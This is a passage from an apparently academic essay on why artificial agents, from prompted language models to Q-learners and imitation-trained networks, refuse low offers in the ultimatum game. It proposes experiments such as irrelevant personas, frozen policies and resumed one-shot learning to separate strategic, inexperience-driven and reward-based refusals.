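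A *small* persona effect is no easier to interpret. GPT-5.1's constant acceptance might come from a firm default that personas can't shift, or equally from treating all five personas as reasons to accept, which the table of reasons shows is easy to do.

The two interpretations predict different effects from prompt changes that have no bearing on fairness, such as rewording the rules or giving the model the persona of a keen gardener or someone who lives by the sea. If the model has a default preference, its threshold should stay about the same under these changes. If the threshold depends only on the character the text suggests, these changes may move it about as much as a persona that mentions fairness would. The table gives invented thresholds for the two cases.

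| Prompts | A default that instructions override | No stable preference |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty neutral wordings | 24–28% | 8–42% |
| Twenty irrelevant personas | 23–29% | 5–45% |
| Fair persona | 45% | 45% |
| Kind persona | 5% | 5% |

An experiment with only relevant personas would produce just the last two rows, which are identical. The personas in the studies by Ferraz's and Yadav's teams all concern selfishness or fairness, so their results can't distinguish the two cases. Adding irrelevant personas would require no new equipment and only a few hundred more conversations per offer.

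The neutral prompts should include some without any system prompt, because an instruction to be a helpful assistant is itself a mild persona. The experimenter also has to decide in advance how much the thresholds can vary and still count as stable. A reasonable standard is that they vary much less across irrelevant prompts than between the fair and kind personas. In the second column, the thresholds under irrelevant prompts span 6 percentage points, while those for the fair and kind personas are 40 points apart. In the third column, the thresholds under irrelevant prompts span 40 points, as much as those under the relevant personas.

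A narrow range of thresholds is not enough to show a preference, because a model that repeats a remembered answer, or accepts everything out of agreeableness, would also give the same threshold under every neutral prompt. The experimenter should therefore repeat the neutral prompts with a payoff for rejecting, as in Bin Tareaf's test, and check whether the threshold moves in the direction a preference would imply. If it does under every neutral prompt, the model has a default preference about unequal splits, in the sense that matters for predicting its choices, even if one sentence in a prompt can override it.

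## Testing responders trained by reinforcement learning

A responder trained by reinforcement learning on payoffs alone can't be recalling published results or playing a persona. If it refuses a low offer, the cause must be its reward, its starting values, the proposers it trained against or the amount of training it had. The experimenter knows all of these and can change any of them and retrain the agent.

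### Why a selfish learner may keep refusing

Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, use one of the simplest learning rules. Each player has a number, called a propensity, for each of its strategies. It picks strategy *k* with a probability equal to that strategy's share of the total, and then adds its payoff *x* to the propensity of the strategy it used:

*pₖ* = *qₖ* / Σ*qⱼ*, and then *qₖ* ← *qₖ* + *x*.

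The rule doesn't depend on the other player's payoff or on later rounds, so a responder that follows it can't be refusing out of fairness or in the hope of better offers.

In a simple example, a proposer can offer either 1 or 5 from a pie of 10. The responder has two strategies, which are to accept both offers or to accept only 5. All four propensities start at 5, so each player is equally likely to use either strategy. Offering 1 earns the proposer 9 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 4.5 on average, while offering 5 always earns 5. The proposer therefore tends to shift towards the fair offer.

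The responder has much less to learn from. Accepting an offer of 1 adds 1 to the propensity of the accept-everything strategy and raises its probability from 50 to 55 per cent. A fair offer adds 5 to whichever strategy the responder was using. If that was the strategy that refuses 1, its probability rises to 67 per cent, even though the responder hasn't refused anything.

Roth and Erev simulated a fuller version of the game, in which proposers demanded 1 to 9 units out of 10 and responders set the highest demand they would accept. They ran each version of their model 100 times from random starting points. When the model dropped strategies that had become very unlikely, the most common demand after 100,000 rounds was 9 in only five of the 100 runs. When players kept experimenting and gradually forgot old payoffs, it was 8 or 9 in 92 runs, and five longer runs all reached 9 within a million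 rounds. Selfish learners that never stop experimenting do reach the textbook solution, but it can take far longer than most training runs would allow.

The results of training also depend on the learner's initial propensities. Roth and Erev took these from the first two rounds of human play in four countries. In a typical simulation based on Israeli play, the most common demand moved from 5 to 6 by about the fourth round, while in a typical one based on Slovenian play it was still 5 after 1,000 rounds. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about a learning rule, and experimenters should repeat it from different starting values.

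Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning To Be Imperfect*, reach a similar result with evolutionary dynamics. In their model, large populations of proposers and responders divide a pie of 40, and the share *xᵢ* of players using strategy *i* grows when its payoff π*ᵢ* beats the population's average:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *xᵢ*(π*ᵢ* − average payoff).

Starting from an even mix of strategies, proposers settled on offering 9 out of 40, or 22.5 per cent. Gale and colleagues then let a fraction of each population learn at random, as if confusing this game with another, and found that the outcome depended on which population had the larger random fraction.

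| Noise among proposers | Noise among responders | Most common final offer (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 |
| 1% | 1% | 7 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1 |

They expect responders to be the noisier side, because a mistake about a tiny offer costs a responder almost nothing. When they made noise depend on how much was at stake, the final offer was 9 in all sixteen settings they tried. They warn against taking the figure of 20 per cent seriously, since it changes with the kind of mistakes responders make. (This is also the basis of Akdeniz and van Veelen's criticism of the model.)

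By the end of these simulations, proposers rarely make offers that responders would refuse. An agent's training log may therefore contain almost no refusals even though the agent would refuse low offers, and the experimenter has to make some to find this out.

Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003), in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, tested the theory on people by giving proposers and responders different amounts of experience. They report that this design made the predicted learning by responders observable for the first time. Cooper and Dutcher's later pooled data suggest the opposite, so it is unclear how well the theory describes people. With artificial agents, the experimenter chooses the learning rule and can check how well the theory describes them.

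### Q-learning and the weight on the future

The responders in recent simulations mostly use Q-learning, which extends the simple learner described at the start by adding the value of what comes next. The agent stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving a reward *x* and arriving in a new situation *s*′, it updates that value:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − η) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η [*x* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

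The learning rate η sets how much the latest experience counts. (Papers usually write it as α, which here is the weight on being behind.) The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much future rewards count. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value but occasionally tries one at random (exploration).

When γ is zero, this is the same as the simple learner, which learns to accept any positive offer, whatever its starting values, if it tries both actions often enough. If the value of accepting an offer *y* starts at *Q₀*, then after *n* acceptances it is *y* − (1 − η)ⁿ(*y* − *Q₀*), which approaches *y*. Each refusal shrinks the value of refusing towards zero.

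A positive γ can reverse this if refusing changes later offers. Suppose a proposer offers 3 out of 10 every round but would offer 5 from then on after a single refusal. Always accepting is worth 3 / (1 − γ) and refusing once is worth 5γ / (1 − γ), so refusing is worth more when γ is above 0.6. For example, refusing is worth 45 and accepting 30 when γ is 0.9, compared with about 0.6 and 3.3 when γ is 0.1.

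*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated two Q-learners that took turns as proposer and responder. Each could offer 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the pie, and set the minimum it would accept at one of the same three levels. Each agent observed the previous round's offer and minimum. With a learning rate (η) of 0.1 and a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, equal splits dominated. When γ was lowered to 0.1, only low offers and low minimums survived. When both were 0.9, the agents overwrote their experience too quickly for fairness to become stable. Fairness therefore required agents to both retain past experience and give future rewards a high weight.

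Zheng and colleagues also traced how pairs reached the equal split. In a pair that had settled on the 30 per cent offer, the responder would try a minimum of one half, and the deal would fail. Sometimes the proposer then raised its offer, and both stayed at the equal split. Otherwise the responder went back to accepting 30 per cent. By refusing, the responder gives up a payoff now for the chance of larger ones later, and the break-even calculation above fits how the results changed with the size of the low offer. When the low offer was 10 per cent, refusing once would be worthwhile at any γ above 0.2, and nearly all choices were fair. When it was 45 per cent, the break-even point was 0.9, the same as the agents' γ, and fair and low choices were about equally common. The calculation assumes fixed roles and a proposer who gives in at once, so the close match at 45 per cent may be partly luck,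 though the simulations gave similar results with fixed roles.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising accumulated reward is enough to explain fair behaviour, and they compare their agents with people who refuse low offers. But many of those people were playing strangers once, while the agents faced the same partner for about 100 million rounds. Even in a larger simulation of 50 agents, each played repeatedly with the same two neighbours and kept separate values for each. The simulation shows how repeated dealings can teach an agent to refuse, but it doesn't explain refusal in a one-shot game, except as a habit carried over from repeated play. Some economists raise the same objection about people, that their one-shot refusals may be a carried-over habit.

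### Fairness as part of the reward

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, gave their agents a second thing to learn. Each agent kept one table of values for money and another for fairness. The fairness table received a reward *r* whenever both players ended up with the same amount, and nothing otherwise. To choose an action, the agent combined the two:

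combined value = (1 − ω) × money value + ω × fairness value.

The three offers and three minimums were the same as before, with η at 0.1 and γ at 0.9, but the roles were fixed. With ω at zero, the agents chose the equal split about 85 per cent of the time. As ω rose, proposers offered the equal split more reliably. Responders' usual minimum was one half at low ω, dropped to 30 per cent at moderate ω and then returned to one half as ω rose further.

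The table helps explain this by comparing what a responder gets from accepting and from refusing a 30 per cent offer in a single round, with an *r* of 0.2 and a pie of 1. Refusing earns the fairness reward because both players then get nothing, which counts as equal.

| Fairness weight ω | Accepting 0.3 is worth | Refusing is worth | Most common minimum in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
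| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.5 |

At a weight of 0.2, refusing is worth less than accepting in the round itself, so holding out for half can benefit the responder only by bringing better offers later. At 0.5, the proposer offers half anyway because of its own fairness reward, so the responder has little reason to hold out. At 0.8, refusing is worth more than accepting even if the game ends there. The same minimum of one half therefore seems to be strategic at 0.2 but to come from the reward itself at 0.8.

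Zhang and colleagues call the responders in the middle range "forgiving" because they would accept an occasional low offer from a fair proposer. That may be too generous, since the responder is choosing between policies that almost never differ in practice. Once proposers always choose the equal split, low offers come only from exploration, about once in 300 rounds, and the two lower minimums give identical results when the offer is half.

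This fairness reward also differs from the Fehr–Schmidt function. In a one-round choice, a bonus for equality has the same effect as a fixed penalty for inequality, as large for a 49–51 split as for a 10–90 split. When ω is 1, money doesn't count, and responders chose all three minimums about equally often. A responder who chooses the highest minimum, 80 per cent, rejects an equal split, but the outcome is still equal because both players get nothing.

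Zhang and colleagues then ran a version in which the proposer cared only about money and observed only its own previous offer. If the responder had no fairness reward either, both agents settled on the low offer, although selfish agents with fuller information had mostly reached the equal split. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that what agents can observe strongly affects what they learn. When the responder's fairness reward was large enough, the selfish proposer learned to offer half. The refusals in this version clearly came from the reward, since strategic learning alone had produced none that lasted.

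### Copied refusals and language models trained to bargain

An agent can also learn to refuse by imitation. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to impersonate "a human called Jerry" and complete the sentence "Jerry decides to" after each possible offer out of $10. They collected ten answers per offer and trained a small neural network to reproduce how often Jerry accepted each one. In a second version, Jerry cared a lot about fairness. For comparison, another agent learned only from the money it received.

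The comparison agent accepted any split. The "human" responder refused offers below about $2, and the proposer it trained with learned to offer $2. With the "fair" responder, offers settled near half of the total.

Coletta and colleagues point out that this resembles human results. They want humanlike behaviour, so they don't mind if GPT-4 was repeating its training text. But that possibility matters a great deal to anyone asking why an agent refuses. The network refuses $1 because GPT-4 wrote that Jerry would, and GPT-4 may have written that because people in published experiments did. Neither the network nor GPT-4 learned to refuse from payoffs.

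Researchers also train language models on bargaining rewards. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a buyer trained from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The buyer's reward favours low prices but also depends on closing the deal. The trained buyer earned nearly twice the reward of GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, the strongest model in the comparison without this training. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) studies sellers of different model sizes trained by reinforcement learning, and *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) studies training for trade between two parties who each know something the other doesn't.

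In price negotiations, turning down an offer can bring a better one. A buyer trained on them by reinforcement learning might refuse a poor final offer because holding out usually worked in training, or it might have learned to recognise a last chance and accept the offer. Researchers can test this by giving the model the same set of one-shot offers before and after the bargaining training. If it refuses 20 per cent of low offers before and 60 per cent after, the training has raised the refusal rate by 40 percentage points, and researchers can study that increase separately from what the model had already learned from text.

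Researchers could also reward a language model with the Fehr–Schmidt utility instead of money. With α at 0.5, the model should learn to reject offers below a quarter of the total, even if every training game is a single round with a stranger.

### Freezing the policy and resuming learning

A trained agent can refuse an offer because of strategic learning, too little experience of low offers, or fairness written into its reward. To tell these causes apart, the experimenter first freezes the policy by stopping all updates and switching off exploration, then presents single low offers. This step measures the agent's current behavior but can't identify the cause, because all three can produce the same refusals.

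A person or a language model can be told that nothing follows the game, but a Q-learner can't use that information unless its observations distinguish a last round from any other. It applies the values it learned under the training incentives, so a frozen agent that refuses an offer of 1 in a one-shot game may still be following a strategy for repeated games.

The agent also needs observations and actions that suit the test. In the simulations by Zheng's and Zhang's teams, the responder chooses a minimum acceptable offer based on the previous round. A one-shot game has no previous round, so the experimenter would have to test the responder with all nine possible histories. The lowest minimum these responders can choose is 30 per cent, so they would reject an offer of 10 per cent whatever they had learned. An agent that sees the offer and then accepts or rejects it is much easier to test.

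The next step is to let the agent resume learning with its original reward. Each low offer now comes from a different stranger, and the game ends once the agent responds, so the learning update has no term for future rewards.

For example, an agent might be offered 1 from a pie of 10 after training has left it with a value of 2.5 for rejecting that offer and 1 for accepting it. Its learning rate is 0.1 and its reward is money. Each refusal now earns nothing and cuts the value of rejecting by a tenth, to 2.25, then 2.03, and so on. After eight refusals the value is 1.08, still above the value of accepting. After nine it is 0.97, and the agent accepts the next offer. Accepting earns 1, which equals the value already learned for it, so the agent keeps accepting.

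If the reward includes inequity aversion, with α at 0.5, accepting is worth 1 − 0.5 × 8 = −3, because it leaves the agent 8 behind, while rejecting is worth 0. An agent that has learned these values keeps refusing for as long as the test runs. Even an agent that started from the earlier values of 2.5 for rejecting and 1 for accepting would accept only three times. The first acceptance, after nine refusals, would lower the value of accepting from 1 to 0.6, and two more would take it below zero, while the value of rejecting never falls below zero. An experimenter who stopped at the first acceptance would wrongly conclude that the refusals had ended.

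Resuming learning with the original reward distinguishes refusals caused by a fairness reward from those caused by strategic learning or inexperience. It doesn't distinguish the last two from each other, because one-shot practice ends both. To separate them, the experimenter can train a new agent from scratch with γ at zero, against proposers who are also learning. Strategic refusals should then never develop, but refusals due to inexperience still can, as they did in Roth and Erev's simulations, whose players gave no weight to the future. To check whether the fairness term was responsible, the experimenter can resume learning in a further run with money as the only reward.

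| Source of refusal | Frozen policy | One-shot practice, original reward | One-shot practice, money only | New agent with γ at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic learning | Refuses | Stops | Stops | Accepts |
| Too little experience | Refuses | Stops | Stops | May refuse |
| Fairness in the reward | Refuses | Continues | Stops | Refuses |

Refusals learned by imitation need a separate check, because the original training used no reward that further training could continue with. If Coletta and colleagues' "human" responder were trained further with money as the reward, its refusals should fade, but if it were trained further to imitate GPT-4's answers, it would keep refusing however many one-shot games it played.

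The one-shot practice has to last long enough for the responder's learned values to adjust. The strategic responder described earlier values refusing an offer of 3 at 45 and accepting it at 30, because both figures include future rounds. In one-shot practice with a learning rate of 0.1 and no exploration, it would refuse 26 more times, with acceptances in between, and stop refusing only after around the 70th offer. Its behaviour over the first 50 offers could easily be mistaken for a persistent but inconsistent dislike of low offers.

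The money-only run can take much longer. An agent that values accepting at −3 and rejecting at 0 will accept only when it explores. It needs 14 acceptances, each paying 1, before it values accepting more than rejecting. If it explores 1 per cent of the time and picks either action with equal chance, it accepts about once in 200 offers, so it needs roughly 2,800 offers to switch. In a test of 100 offers, it would wrongly appear to refuse whatever the reward. Raising the exploration rate during practice, or making the agent accept a few dozen offers, avoids this mistake.

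### Does a designed-in fairness term count as the agent's own preference?

When an agent is rewarded for equal splits, its refusal of an unequal one shows only that the training worked, not that fairness arises without being rewarded. But even though a researcher in effect told the agent to refuse, it doesn't follow that the preference belongs to someone else. An agent that accepts an offer of 1 does so because a researcher chose money as its reward, and its interest in money is no more its own than the other agent's interest in equality.

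People's preferences have outside causes too. Gale and colleagues attribute refusals to habit and say that talk of fairness is often a rationalisation. In their view, the habit persists because the sums are too small and the occasions too rare for people to unlearn it. If conditioning disqualifies a preference, it also disqualifies the preferences behind many human refusals.

A more serious difficulty is that the reward isn't part of the trained agent. After training, a simple Q-learner has a table with an entry of −3 for accepting an offer of 1, but the entry doesn't record whether its value is low because the amount was small or because the gap was large. The experimenter can test which of these the agent responds to by offering 1 from a pie of 2. This split is equal, so accepting is worth 1 under the reward used in training. If the agent's table lists only the offer, the entry will still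 be −3, and the agent will refuse the equal split because it has learned to reject an offer of 1 whatever the size of the pie.

An agent that observes both players' payoffs and has trained on pies of several sizes might get this right. The experimenter can then test it with offers, pies and rejection payoffs that never came up in training. If α is 0.5, the agent should accept 30 out of 100 and reject 20, even if it trained only on pies of 10 or less. If its choices still follow the function in new cases, then for the purpose of predicting its choices, the agent has a preference about unequal shares.

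In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, purely selfish proposers learned to offer half when the responder's fairness reward was large enough. The refusals changed the proposers' behaviour much as a norm would, although neither agent had any concept of a norm. This is some evidence against another reason for doubt that Niszczota and Antoniou describe, the view that a machine's refusal has no social meaning because it doesn't enforce a norm.
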